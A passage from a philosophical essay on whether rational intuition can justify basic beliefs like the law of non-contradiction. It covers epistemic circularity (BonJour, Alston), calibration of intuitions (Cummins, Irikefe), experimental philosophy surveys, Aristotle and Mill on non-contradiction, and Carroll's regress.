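- (c) This reason has to be one that the believer possesses. It isn't enough that the reason exists.
- (d) To possess it, the believer must justifiably believe the premises of an argument that the original belief is likely to be true.
- (e) If the original belief is about the world of experience, at least one of those premises is too.
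- (f) So the supposedly basic belief depends on another justified belief about the world of experience, and it isn't basic after all.

Suppose a man believes there is a cup in front of him. By (d), he must justifiably believe something like "I formed this belief by looking in good light" and "beliefs formed by looking in good light are mostly true". Step (e) holds because he can't know both of these without experience. If he could, he could work out without experience that there is probably a cup in front of him. BonJour had already defended (c) in his 1978 paper by appealing to responsibility. He argued that a person who accepts a belief without having any reason to think it true is neglecting the pursuit of truth, even if there is a reason they don't know about.

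BonJour didn't apply this argument to logic and arithmetic. On his 1985 view, as Plantinga describes it, people are justified in believing that two and one are three because they can see that it is necessarily true, and they need no further reason to think it necessary. Plantinga suspects "an arbitrary partiality" here, and Reid's question about the shop applies. But BonJour needed the exemption, because he defended his coherence theory of empirical knowledge by reasoning a priori that a system of beliefs which stays coherent for long enough is likely to be true.

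If we drop the exemption, we can apply BonJour's argument to the law of non-contradiction. Step (e) drops out, since the law isn't about the world of experience in particular. But the believer still needs a justification for thinking that beliefs with mark M are mostly true, and it seems she must get it from intuition. The circularity argument is therefore roughly BonJour's argument applied to the beliefs he exempted.

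So it may also inherit the problems of BonJour's argument. Howard-Snyder objects that (c) begs the question, since foundationalists deny that a justified belief always needs support from beliefs of this kind. He also argues that (c) and (d) together lead to scepticism about everything. To be justified in believing that there is a cup, the man must justifiably believe that this belief has the right feature. He must also justifiably believe that this second belief has the right feature, and so on without end. Howard-Snyder says that by about the fourth step he can barely hold the required thought in his head for a moment. Nobody has infinitely many justified beliefs of this sort, so nobody would be justified in believing anything, including (c) and (d).

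BonJour answered that the reason needn't be an explicit belief about one's own beliefs. Howard-Snyder replies that the person must still have the beliefs in some form, even if he never puts them into words, and that infinitely many unspoken beliefs of such complexity are no easier to have. A weaker requirement would be that the man *would* be justified in believing the premises if he considered them. But then his belief about the cup doesn't depend on any other belief he actually has, so it can be basic.

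Alston (1986) makes a similar point in *Epistemic Circularity*. Suppose that meeting some condition isn't enough to justify a belief unless the person also justifiably believes that beliefs meeting the condition are mostly true. By the same reasoning, meeting the condition and having this extra belief wouldn't be enough either, because the person would need a further belief about the combination. Some condition must eventually be enough on its own, and Alston asks, "But if at some point, why not at the outset?"

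This reply seems fair, and it defeats premise 3 if the premise means that an intuition can't justify a person's belief until that person has justified a principle about intuitions. A child who finds it obvious that two and two are four has no such principle, and it would be strange to conclude that she has no reason for her belief. But premise 3 is much more plausible as a demand on philosophers. If a foundationalist says that the law of non-contradiction deserves trust and the gambler's hunch doesn't, it is reasonable to ask what supports that claim. She may be justified in believing the law and still be unable to show, without relying on intuition, why it deserves more trust than the hunch.

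### Three kinds of circle

An argument can be called circular in at least three senses. In the simplest, which Alston calls logical circularity, the conclusion is one of the premises, as in "Nothing is both so and not so, therefore nothing is both so and not so." This inference is valid, but it cannot establish the law of non-contradiction, since anyone entitled to the premise was already entitled to the conclusion.

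Alston calls the second kind epistemic circularity. Suppose someone wants to know whether their eyesight is reliable, so they keep a record of what they believe they see and whether it is there. At nine o'clock they believed there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and there was. After many entries, 97 per cent of the beliefs turn out to be true, and they conclude that their eyesight is reliable. This conclusion isn't among the premises, but they relied on eyesight to establish the premises. To find out whether there really was a goldfinch, they had to look, ask a friend who looked, or look at a photograph.

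Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, give a precise definition based on Alston's work. An argument is epistemically circular for a person if:

- its conclusion is that some source of belief is reliable,
- the person believes at least one of the premises as a result of using that source, and
- the person would not have been justified in believing those premises without using it.

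Whether an argument is circular therefore depends on who uses it as well as on the argument itself. Alston remarks that beings with some other way of finding out about goldfinches could use the same argument without circularity. He calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from it. He thinks the senses, memory, introspection and reasoning are plausibly basic, and Lynch and Silva include rational intuition in their list.

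An argument is rule-circular if it uses the rule of inference it is meant to justify, even if its premises don't include its conclusion. For example, people who expect the future to be like the past can argue that such expectations will usually be right because they have usually been right so far. The premise is only about the past, but anyone who draws the conclusion is expecting the future to be like the past. Logicians face the same difficulty when they try to prove a basic rule such as modus ponens, which takes us from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q".

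A critic who uses premise 4 mainly accuses the foundationalist of epistemic circularity, because the foundationalist relies on an intuition to defend the reliability of some intuitions. When the critic adds that any other evidence requires the use of logic, the added charge is rule-circularity. The critic does not accuse the foundationalist of simply assuming her conclusion as a premise.

This matters because Alston denies that epistemic circularity always prevents an argument from justifying its conclusion. Suppose that a person is justified in believing what they see as long as they have no reason to doubt it, even if they haven't first justified any principle about eyesight. Then they can be justified in believing every entry in the goldfinch record, and the record can give them a justification for the general claim that they didn't have before. They trusted their eyes all along, but only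 in practice, like people who have never thought about the question. Alston admits that the argument is no use against someone who seriously doubts their eyes, since that person won't accept the entries.

The standard objection to this uses the example of a crystal ball. A fortune-teller consults her ball on Monday to see whether it is raining in Lisbon, and sees rain. On Tuesday she checks the result by consulting the ball about Monday's weather in Lisbon, and sees rain again. After a year of this, she has an excellent record and concludes that the ball is reliable. Her argument has the same form as the argument about eyesight. In a passage from 1993 that the Internet Encyclopedia quotes, Alston concedes that the same kind of argument can support any practice, "no matter how disreputable", and that we wanted a way to tell the trustworthy sources from the others.

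Alston can still say that the two arguments differ, because the premises about goldfinches are justified and those about Lisbon aren't. Bondy thinks this is not enough. He compares the person with the record to someone with a heavy cold who sniffs the milk to see whether it is off. The milk would smell the same to them either way, so the lack of a sour smell gives them no reason to think it is good. Likewise, a self-checked record will look good whether or not the source is reliable, so Bondy concludes that it never gives a reason to believe the source is reliable.

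Bondy's comparison is a little too strong for eyesight. Bad eyes might show a goldfinch at one glance and an empty branch at the next, and the fortune-teller's ball might show sunshine on Tuesday where it had shown rain on Monday. A source can fail its own test, so passing is some evidence that it is reliable, though not much, since a consistently wrong source would pass too. We can't get even this weak evidence for the law of non-contradiction, because we need the law to recognise that two results conflict.

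Alston also shows how an epistemic circle can turn into a logical one. Suppose the person with the record has to show that they are *justified* in believing each entry. They appeal to the principle that beliefs based on sight are justified unless there is evidence against them, and then have to show that they are justified in accepting this principle. On Alston's view, a way of forming beliefs justifies them only if it is reliable, so they have to appeal to the claim that their eyesight is reliable, which is what they set out to justify. A foundationalist who agrees to defend every step of her case for intuition will also end up in a logical circle.

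But Alston argues that every source of belief faces the same problem. If we insist on showing that every premise is justified, we either go on for ever or come back to something we have already used. He concludes that no belief can have this complete kind of justification. A critic who demands it of intuition would therefore have to give up beliefs about cups and goldfinches as well.

### Starting from clear instances

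Chisholm's particularism offers foundationalists a way to choose a mark without relying on a principle. They begin with intuitions that plainly deserve trust, such as that everything is identical to itself, that nothing is both so and not so, and that two and two are four. They compare these with intuitions that plainly don't deserve trust, such as a gambler's feeling that he is due a win. Then they look for a feature that the good ones have and the bad ones lack.

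The difficulty is that the mark depends on who picks the instances of rational intuition. A logician in 1895 might well have listed naive comprehension among them, and any mark that fitted her list would have counted it as rational. A particularist today leaves it off because it leads to a contradiction. This is a good reason, but it relies on another item on the list, and the method gives no way to decide which of two conflicting items to drop.

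Careful people can also draw up different lists. Most logicians would include the law of excluded middle, that every proposition is either true or not true. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer denied that we may rely on this law in reasoning about infinite collections. If he and a more traditional logician each worked out a mark from their own instances, they might get different marks, and each mark would support the list it came from. The fortune-teller can also be a particularist, taking what she saw in the ball on Monday as her clear instances.

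A particularist might compare logic with grammar. Children can tell that "the dog chased the cat" is good English long before anyone teaches them a rule, and linguists work out the rules from what native speakers accept. Nobody thinks that linguists should justify the rules first. But native speakers' judgements are bound to be mostly right, because what counts as good English depends on what they accept. Whether there is a set for every condition doesn't depend on what logicians accept. Frege accepted that there is, and Russell showed that this leads to a contradiction.

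The comparison still supports part of Chisholm's view. People do recognise some good reasons before they can state a general principle about reasons, and it is hard to see how they could arrive at a principle otherwise. If so, premise 2 is false when it means that nobody can reasonably trust one intuition over another until they have a principle. But particularism can't give someone who doubts the chosen instances a reason to accept the mark. Like the goldfinch argument, the argument for the mark relies on a track record. It is that the instances have the mark and are true, and the particularist knows by intuition that they are true.

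### Which premise each reply denies

Sceptics about intuition can accept all four premises, but everyone else must reject at least one, or a particular reading of one. The main replies divide as follows.

| Reply | Premise denied | Reason for denying it |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever seems true is reasonable to believe until a defeater turns up | 1 | Even the gambler had a little justification before he learned how roulette works |
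| Particularism | 2 | People can recognise good intuitions before they have a principle |
| Rationalism of BonJour's later kind | 3 | Seeing that something must be true is already a reason to believe it |
| Reliabilism | 3 | Intuitions with the mark must in fact be mostly true, but the believer doesn't have to show that they are |
| Entitlement | 3 | People can have a right to rely on a principle without evidence, so relying on it isn't arbitrary |
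| Checking intuitions from outside | 4 | Other evidence can support intuitions without replacing them as a source of justification |
| Defending intuition by intuition | 4 | Some epistemic circles do no harm |
| Appeal to understanding | 4 | What it takes to understand a concept explains why intuitions about it are mostly true |
| Coherentism | 4 | Beliefs can justify one another, so dependence on other beliefs is no defect, though none of them is then basic |

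## Checking intuitions from outside: calibration and experiments

A cook who doubts her kitchen scales can test them with an unopened one-kilogram bag of sugar. If they read 1,000 grams, she has some reason to trust them when she weighs plums. She still needs the scales for the plums, which have no weight printed on them. If we could check intuitions like this, premise 4 of the circularity argument would be false. We would have evidence from outside intuition that certain intuitions are mostly true, and we would still need intuition for the questions that the evidence doesn't reach.

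### Galileo's telescope

Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, argues that nobody can usefully check philosophical intuitions. He criticizes reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles to fit intuitions about cases, and giving up some intuitions to fit the principles, until the two agree. Cummins thinks this method gets its authority from its resemblance to the way scientists adjust theories and observations to each other, but scientists can test the instruments they observe with.

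The main example in Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* is Galileo's telescope. When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, his critics could fairly ask whether the telescope had produced them. Cummins says the proper response was to calibrate the telescope by pointing it at something whose size, shape and colour people already knew and seeing what distortions it introduced.

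To calibrate intuition we would need an answer key, and Cummins sets four conditions for one. The answers must concern the same subject as the intuitions. They can't come from the intuitions under test. They can't come from any other source that itself needs calibrating, which rules out asking experts for their intuitions. And they can't cover only cases on which everyone already agrees, since everyone would pass such a test.

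Cummins thinks that only a finished theory of the subject could provide an independent check on intuitions, since we might accept the theory for its simplicity and elegance and not because it fits our intuitions. But anyone with a finished theory of knowledge or justice could use it to answer every question about the subject. Intuition can therefore be "calibrated only when it is not needed", and he concludes that it is useless as evidence. He guesses that intuitions come from theories that people hold without noticing, and that these theories are probably inaccurate.

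The problem looks even worse for logic. Someone choosing a finished theory of logic for its elegance would presumably reject any candidate that contradicted itself, and so would be using the law of non-contradiction to choose the theory that was supposed to justify it.

### The regress of calibrators

Cummins's argument needs a general premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts roughly like this: a source of evidence justifies a belief only if we have independent justification for thinking the source reliable. This is sensible for telescopes and kitchen scales, but if it holds for every source, it leads back to the problem of the criterion, since whatever we use to calibrate intuition needs calibrating too. If nobody can complete this series of calibrations, the premise leaves all our beliefs unjustified, and intuition is no worse than any other source. If we may stop at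 an uncalibrated source, the premise is false, and Cummins has to explain why we may not stop at intuition.

Irikefe gives the example of an eye test, in which a patient reads letters from a chart and an ophthalmologist says whether she got them right. But the ophthalmologist knows what the letters are because he has looked at them, and anyone who tested his eyes looked at a chart too. By Cummins's conditions, then, nobody has ever calibrated eyesight. Galileo's telescope doesn't meet them either, since his contemporaries relied on their eyes to know the size and shape of the things he could test it on. Irikefe also quotes the philosopher Edouard Machery, who points out that Galileo could calibrate his telescope on towers but not on the landscape of the Moon, a gap that Galileo's opponent Martin Horky exploited.

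Brian Weatherson thinks that perception still has an advantage over intuition. We have several senses, so we can check sight against touch, but it is hard to see how to divide intuitions into kinds that could check one another. Irikefe replies that this is like using an uncalibrated mercury thermometer to calibrate a platinum one. But if two thermometers that work on different principles agreed to a tenth of a degree on a hundred days, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for neither to be measuring the temperature. So Weatherson seems to be right that perception has some support that intuition mostly lacks, although this support falls short of what Cummins demands. Agreement between different people's intuitions is weaker evidence, because people have similar brains and could agree by sharing the same errors, like thermometers from the same faulty batch.

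Bealer holds that we may reject a source if the best theory based on our other sources implies that it is unreliable, but only if it is intuitively less basic than they are. For example, we may use observation to discredit a political leader's pronouncements, but not sight alone to discredit touch. In a later essay, *Intuition, Thought Experiments, and the A Priori*, Casullo imagines people who find it intuitive that their leader's pronouncements are as basic as observation. Under Bealer's rule, nothing they observe could discredit the leader. Anyone who objects that they have ranked the sources wrongly is relying on a different intuition.

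Casullo tries to avoid circularity by looking for evidence that rationalists and empiricists already accept. Both agree that we know a good deal of logic, mathematics and science, and disagree only about where some of this knowledge comes from. He therefore wants psychologists to find out which processes produce intuitions, whether experience plays a part in them, how often intuitions conflict, how reliable they are, and what explains their reliability. He thinks introspection can't settle the first two questions, because two intuitions may both seem necessary even though one comes from a lifetime of experience and the other doesn't.

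### Checking a part and trusting the rest

The cook needed only one known weight and a rough idea of how scales work, such as that the reading rises steadily with the load, rather than a complete list of the weights of things. Irikefe reports that Jonathan Weinberg and four colleagues proposed a similar method for intuition, called extrapolative calibration, in 2012. It starts from a set of cases with known answers and uses a theory of how the instrument works to justify trusting it in other cases. This avoids Cummins's conclusion that calibration makes the instrument pointless.

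Weinberg and his colleagues think philosophers could in principle calibrate intuitions but can't do it yet. Everyday intuitions, such as that a friend knows when her train leaves, may be mostly right, but we have no theory that lets us extend this to the strange cases in philosophy books. We do have a theory that would extend experts' careful intuitions to such cases, but nobody has established enough right answers to start from.

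Irikefe thinks that everyday intuitions are enough. He argues that the missing theory is that people judge philosophers' examples with the same ability they use to judge each other in ordinary life. He limits the claim to cases that could easily happen, such as someone reading the time from a stopped clock, and excludes cases such as rays from outer space giving a man a brain lesion. Similarly, ordinary chess players can make sense of positions they have never seen, because the board and the pieces are the same. He thinks experiments should ultimately settle whether people judge a given case reliably.

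Partial calibration may work for judgements about who knows what, but naive comprehension, the false principle that there is a set for every condition, would have passed it. A logician in 1895 would have found a set for every ordinary condition she tried, such as being a prime number below ten. She also had a plausible explanation, which was that a condition settles which things are members. Her mistake was to extrapolate from these cases to all conditions. Irikefe could say that the condition in Russell's paradox is too exotic to count. But the laws of identity and non-contradiction cover exotic things as well as ordinary ones, so partial calibration could support them at most for ordinary things.

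### Surveys about knowledge

Experiments might still identify some merely psychological intuitions by showing that they depend on something irrelevant to the truth. In *What's epistemology for?*, Weinberg (2006) complains that defenders of intuition have mostly avoided this challenge. He compares them to someone who hears evidence that researchers systematically misuse an instrument and replies by explaining how it could be reliable in principle. He also objects that when two people have opposite intuitions, they can do little except accuse each other of being captive to a theory.

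Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich published the best-known evidence in 2001. They gave short stories to undergraduates at Rutgers University. They used a questionnaire to identify students of European, East Asian or South Asian descent, according to the teaching handout *Experimental Challenges to Intuition, Pt. 1* (2007). In one story, Bob thinks that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. He doesn't know that the Buick has been stolen or that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob "really knows" that Jill drives an American car or "only believes" it.

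Most philosophers say that Bob doesn't know, because his belief, though justified, is true only by luck. They call such stories Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who published two in 1963. Of the 66 students of European descent, 17 (26 per cent) said that Bob really knows. So did 13 of the 23 East Asian students (57 per cent) and 14 of the 23 South Asian students (61 per cent). If these figures had held up, an intuition that philosophers had treated as evidence about knowledge would have depended on family background.

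The reported cultural differences in Gettier intuitions didn't hold up. Kim and Yuan, in *No Cross-Cultural Differences in Gettier Car Case Intuition*, used the same story and question as the original study and found no evidence of a cultural difference. According to Irikefe, Jennifer Nagel gave eight Gettier cases to people from several ethnic groups. About two-thirds of the answers agreed with the philosophers, and neither ethnicity nor gender made a significant difference. *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (2017), by Machery and colleagues, covered 24 sites in 23 countries and 17 languages. According to Irikefe, roughly 70 to 90 per cent of participants gave the philosophers' answer. Later, laboratories in 19 regions gave 4,724 people three stories and found that they were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in ordinary cases than in matching Gettier cases. The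 size of the difference varied from story to story, so wording seems to affect people's answers even where culture doesn't.

In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, Knobe (2021) found the same pattern in many other areas. Researchers had suggested that men and women might differ over fourteen philosophical cases, but a later study found a difference in only one. People also seem to resist irrelevant influences. Early experiments suggested that they judge actions more harshly when something disgusting is nearby, such as a bad smell. But a review of 51 such studies, with 5,102 participants, found an average effect of only 0.11 standard deviations, which fell to about zero after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

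Machery and Stich disagree with Knobe about how much philosophical intuitions differ between demographic groups. In *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, a Daily Nous summary of their reply to an earlier paper by Knobe, they count 90 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, that report such differences. Knobe answers in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* that even these studies show a surprising amount of agreement between groups. For example, in some surveys, participants are asked what a speaker refers to by a name when most of what she believes about its bearer is false. In the first study, in 2004, 56.5 per cent of Western participants and 31.5 per cent of Chinese participants gave the answer that most philosophers favour. When Knobe pooled the data from all the studies in a later review, including the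 first, the figures were 56 per cent for Western participants and 45 per cent for Asian participants. The groups do differ, but there is much more disagreement within each group than between them.

Knobe seems to have the stronger case, but this helps the foundationalist only a little, because stable intuitions can still be false. In a large international study of free will, researchers described a universe in which earlier events determine everything, and asked whether people in it could act freely. Of the participants, 47 per cent said yes and 53 per cent said no, with no significant difference between regions of the world. Whichever answer is right, about half of them were wrong. If humans share a tendency to make certain mistakes, the same mistakes will appear in surveys everywhere.

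Knobe doesn't claim that philosophical intuitions are equally stable across differences in how people think. Psychologists use puzzles to measure how readily people accept the first answer that occurs to them. In the free will study, 42 per cent of people with the lowest score on such a test denied that freedom was possible, compared with 63 per cent of those with the highest. Giving more weight to the intuitions of reflective people therefore seems reasonable as a rule of thumb, but it wouldn't have excluded naive comprehension, which convinced some very reflective people.

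### Experiments on logic

The best-known of these puzzles concerns a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people feel drawn to say that the ball costs 10 cents. If it did, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. Anyone can easily check this from outside by laying the coins on a table.

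Many psychologists used to think that when logic conflicts with what people would expect, intuition produces the wrong answer and slow reasoning corrects it. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this idea in *Fast logic?* (2017), using puzzles with such conflicts. One kind asks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. For example, "Whales can walk" follows from "All mammals can walk" and "Whales are mammals", though it is obviously false. Participants first had to answer very quickly while remembering a pattern of dots, which left them little capacity for reasoning. Then they saw the problem again and could take as long as they liked. When the final answer was correct, the quick answer had usually been correct too.

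So some people seem to recognise that a conclusion follows without consciously working it out. This gives some support to the view that there are intuitions about logic, but speed doesn't distinguish good intuitions from bad ones, since people also give wrong answers quickly. The experiment doesn't rule out a role for experience either. The participants had been to school, and someone who has practised a kind of reasoning for years may do it automatically, as a fluent reader recognises words without spelling them out. Judging that a conclusion follows from two premises is also different from finding it obvious that no statement is both true and false.

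Other experiments have asked people directly about apparent contradictions. In *The Psychology of Vagueness* (2011), Sam Alxatib and Francis Jeffry Pelletier showed 76 people a picture of five men, ranging from 5 feet 4 inches to 6 feet 6 inches tall, and asked whether various statements about each man were true, false or "can't tell". For the middle man, who was 5 feet 11, 45 per cent said it was true that he "is tall and not tall". Far fewer said this of the shortest or the tallest man. David Ripley found something similar in *Contradictions at the Borders* (2011). He showed about 150 students pairs of shapes, each a circle and a square a different distance apart, and asked how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "the circle is near the square and isn't near the square". Agreement was highest for the pairs in the middle of the range, averaging about 4.

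These results count against the claim that everyone finds every instance of the law of non-contradiction obvious, but it is less clear that these people accepted a contradiction. They may have meant that the man is tall compared with most people but not compared with basketball players, which is consistent with the law because these are different respects. Some of Alxatib and Pelletier's other figures suggest that their participants weren't treating the sentence as two separate claims. Only 19 of the 76 said it was true that the man "is not tall", so at least 15 must have accepted "tall and not tall" without accepting "not tall" on its own. Perhaps they took the longer phrase to mean something like "of middling height".

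Even if some participants did mean to accept a contradiction, the law could still be true. A few philosophers, called dialetheists, believe that some contradictions are true, but their arguments don't depend on how many people agree with them. If all 76 participants had rejected the sentence, we would have learned what people find obvious, but not whether they are right.

### What the answers measure

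Bealer, Bengson and others think an intuition is a conscious seeming. On this view, a survey doesn't record intuitions directly, because people can tick a box without anything seeming true to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bengson thinks many survey answers come from guesses, hunches or inferences. Participants may also fill in missing details of a story differently, or use "know" to mean "feel sure". Weinberg, Nichols and Stich tried to exclude people who used the word that way by asking about someone who feels certain how a coin will land. To find out what seems true to participants, a researcher might have to discuss the case with them at length, but many experimental philosophers think this would contaminate the data.

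People's answers may not reflect how things look to them, even when the question is about a photograph. Irikefe mentions a survey of almost 700 American adults in which Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's inaugurations. The Trump photograph was plainly half empty, but 15 per cent of Trump voters said it showed more people, compared with 3 per cent of people who hadn't voted. Irikefe suggests that these voters were willing to doubt their own eyes. It seems at least as likely that the crowd looked smaller to them too and they answered out of loyalty.

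Another difficulty is that we can check few of the intuitions that interest philosophers with the senses, partly because, as Leibniz pointed out, the senses can't show that a truth is necessary. Some intuitions about arithmetic and probability are exceptions. Someone who thinks switching doors makes no difference in the Monty Hall problem can play the game 900 times with three cards and will find that switching wins about 600 times. But there is no comparable game for testing whether every condition has a set, or whether everything is identical to itself.

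Researchers who run experiments on logic need a standard for deciding which answers are errors. For most puzzles this is easy, because everyone accepts the standard after a little thought. But most people would deny that "The Moon is made of cheese" follows from "It is raining and it is not raining", although in standard logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Some logicians reject standard logic for this reason, and researchers can't determine from people's answers whether to mark "no" as a mistake. Similarly, whether the 34 people who called a man "tall and not tall" made a mistake depends partly on what they meant, which further questions might reveal. If they meant it as a contradiction, it also depends on whether the law of non-contradiction holds for borderline cases, and scoring their answer as an error would assume that it does.

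## The laws of identity and non-contradiction as test cases

Researchers rely on the law of non-contradiction when they score answers to logic puzzles, and everyone seems to assume it whenever they argue. Some philosophers treat this as a defence of the law. If nobody can think or talk without it, perhaps foundationalists can safely end the chain of justification there, whatever they decide about other intuitions.

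### Aristotle's challenge to say something

Aristotle thought that nobody should ask for a proof of the law of non-contradiction, but he knew of people who said they rejected it. In Book IV (Γ) of the *Metaphysics*, he offers them a "negative" demonstration, which scholars usually call a refutation.

The opponent only has to say something, even a single word, that means something to himself and to another person. Aristotle doesn't ask him to state that anything is or is not so, because the opponent could then object that the request already assumed the law of non-contradiction. If he won't say even a word, Aristotle calls him no better than a plant and sees no point in arguing with him.

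Suppose he says "man". Aristotle then reasons roughly like this:

1. "Man" means something definite, for example "two-footed animal".
2. So if anything is a man, it has to be a two-footed animal.
3. If it has to be one, it can't fail to be one.
4. So nothing can be a man and at the same time not be a man.

The opponent may reply that the word has several meanings. Aristotle allows this as long as the number is finite, since the opponent could use a separate word for each. If the word had infinitely many meanings, it would have none, and the opponent couldn't reason even with himself.

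Aristotle doesn't call this a proof, because in a proof he would have to supply the starting point himself, and critics could accuse him of assuming what he set out to show. Here the opponent supplies the starting point by speaking. But someone who really accepted contradictions could grant all four steps and add that some things are nevertheless both men and not men. Lear (1980), in *Proof by refutation*, agrees that the argument would not persuade such a person. He thinks Aristotle wrote it for the onlookers, "the back benches of the Academy", who can see that the opponent doesn't live by what he says, since when he thinks he ought to walk to Megara, he sets off instead of staying at home.

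The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* notes that the onlookers might conclude that the law is true, since its truth would explain how anybody can mean anything, or only that nobody can disbelieve it. The second conclusion is easier to defend, but it might be only a fact about people, and a foundationalist needs a reason to think the law is true.

Steps 2 and 3 also rely on Aristotle's view that the world consists of things with fixed natures, such as men, who can turn pale or take up music but can't stop being men and still exist. Lear thinks a more general point survives without this view, which is that asserting anything means ruling something out. If a shopkeeper says "we're open" and then "we aren't open", she has only cancelled her first statement.

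This point seems right, but it doesn't establish the whole law. According to the Stanford entry, Aristotle takes his opponent to reject the law for everything, so a single definite claim is enough to refute him. Someone who accepted only a few contradictions, about peculiar sentences or very large sets, could still mean "two-footed animal" by "man" and would avoid walking into wells.

In a later book, Lear says that Aristotle's argument for the law of non-contradiction begs the question if the law is false but not if it is true. That may be correct, but then nobody can tell whether the argument begs the question until they know whether the law is true.

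### Mill and the critics of psychologism

Aristotle inferred from the law of non-contradiction that nobody can believe a contradiction. He thought that believing something and believing its opposite are contrary properties of the believer, and the law implies that nobody can have contrary properties at once.

John Stuart Mill, by contrast, treated the law of non-contradiction as one of the earliest generalisations people make from experience. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he traced it first to our observation that belief and disbelief are different states of mind that exclude each other. He added that we observe the same exclusion outside the mind, where light is absent wherever there is darkness, and sound wherever there is silence. If this is where the law comes from, our confidence in it is like the nurse's confidence that a baby is ill. It may be well founded, but it rests on past experience,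 so the belief is neither basic nor a priori. And if the observation about belief and disbelief were the only evidence for the law, we would be tempted to call the intuition merely psychological.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, German-speaking philosophers argued intensely between 1890 and 1914 over whether logic is part of psychology. The best-known opponents of this view, which they called psychologism, were Gottlob Frege and Edmund Husserl.

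Husserl replied to Mill in the first volume of his *Logical Investigations* (1900). He doubted that Mill's claim about belief was even true, and asked whether anybody had checked that belief and disbelief exclude each other in people who are delirious or hypnotised, or in animals. A defender of Mill could restrict the claim to normal people in a normal state of mind, but would then have to say exactly what counts as normal. Husserl's deeper objection was that Mill's claim is about which states of mind can occur together in one person, while the law of non-contradiction is about which statements can be true together. He compared thinking to a calculating machine. Its answers agree with arithmetic, but we explain its movements by the laws of mechanics, which nobody would mistake for the laws of arithmetic.

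Frege had made a similar point about identity in 1893, in the preface to the book whose axiom Russell later refuted. His main target was the logician Benno Erdmann. Frege contrasted the law that every object is identical with itself with the claim that people in 1893 find it impossible to regard an object as different from itself. The claim about people could become false if people changed, but the law doesn't mention people. Frege then imagined beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours. A psychological logician could only report that they have their laws and we have ours, whereas Frege would say that they suffered from a previously unknown kind of madness.

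Husserl and Frege were right that the laws of logic aren't about minds, but this doesn't show that our intuitions of the laws are rational. A gambler's belief that red will come up next is about a roulette wheel, not his mind, and his certainty is still merely psychological. To defend our confidence in non-contradiction, a foundationalist has to explain why we are right to have it. A correct account of what the law is about doesn't explain that, nor does it rule out Mill's claim that we learned the law by observing light and darkness.

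One objection to that claim is that we are more confident in logic than observation could justify. Dogramaci (2010), in *Knowledge of Validity*, makes this point about *modus ponens* (from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q"). We have seen it work many times, but mathematicians had that sort of evidence for Fermat's Last Theorem for centuries, and they weren't entitled to full confidence until Andrew Wiles proved it. Other conjectures with many confirming instances have turned out to be false, such as George Pólya's conjecture about prime factors, which holds for every number up to 906,150,256 and fails for the next one. A follower of Mill could reply that we are overconfident about logic. Seron, in *The Ideality of Logic*, argues that three of Husserl's arguments are not enough on their own to prove his claims, including the claim that logical knowledge can't come from experience.

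A better objection is that Mill's observations don't test the law. Darkness is the absence of light, so we couldn't have discovered that the two never occur together the way we might discover that two species of bird never share a wood. If a friend told us that a cellar was both lit and not lit, we would assume that he meant different corners or different times, or that he was joking. We use the law to decide which reports to believe, so it is not surprising that our records contain no exceptions.

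### Carroll's regress

Arguments about the laws of logic have to use rules of inference, and it is natural to ask what justifies the rules. Lewis Carroll showed how hard this is in 1895, in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. Besson (2019), in *Knowledge of Logical Generality and the Possibility of Deductive Reasoning*, uses a simpler example than Carroll's, which came from Euclid. The Tortoise accepts these two premises:

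1. It is day.
2. If it is day, it is light.

He doesn't yet accept that it is light, and he challenges Achilles to force him to. Achilles says that the conclusion follows, and gets the Tortoise to accept this as well:

3. If 1 and 2 are true, it is light.

But now there are three premises, and the Tortoise wonders whether he has to accept the conclusion if he accepts all three. Achilles gets him to accept a fourth:

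4. If 1, 2 and 3 are true, it is light.

The Tortoise accepts every premise Achilles offers but questions the step from each longer list to the conclusion, so he never concludes that it is light. The usual lesson is that somebody who reasons by a rule has to be ready to draw the conclusion, but doesn't need to add the rule to their premises. Lear applies this to the law of non-contradiction. On his view, a person who accepts that the door is open rejects the claim that it isn't open simply because they accept the first claim. They don't need the law as a premise, and can arrive at it later by reflecting on what they do.

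This helps a defender of the law against the charge of assuming it as a premise, but it is a problem for the view that intuition justifies our reasoning. Besson describes an argument by Paul Boghossian against BonJour. Suppose a person sees by rational insight that every inference of the form "P, if P then Q, so Q" is valid. To use this insight in drawing a particular conclusion, she has to reason that all such inferences are valid, that this is such an inference, and so that this one is valid, which already relies on much the same rule.

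García-Arnaldos (2018) explains in *¿Intuición o confianza racional?* that BonJour's answer is that the insight is a direct grasp of how the conclusion follows from the premises, not a belief about a general principle. This would avoid the regress. Besson also thinks that people can draw such conclusions without applying a general principle. But the more the insight is like a skill in drawing conclusions, the less clear it is how it could be a reason to believe that the rule is valid, since the gambler also has a habit of drawing conclusions.

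Romina Padro, developing an idea of Saul Kripke's, argues that people couldn't adopt some basic rules by learning them. Someone who has never moved from a claim about everything to a claim about one thing might believe that everything takes up space, yet it doesn't occur to him to conclude that a particular atom does. Suppose we tell him that whatever is true of everything is true of each thing. To use this, he has to apply it to the atom, which is the kind of step he can't take.

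### A circular proof of modus ponens

Logic students learn a quick way to show that modus ponens is valid. They start with a table that gives the truth or falsity of "if P then Q" in each possible case:

| P | Q | If P then Q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

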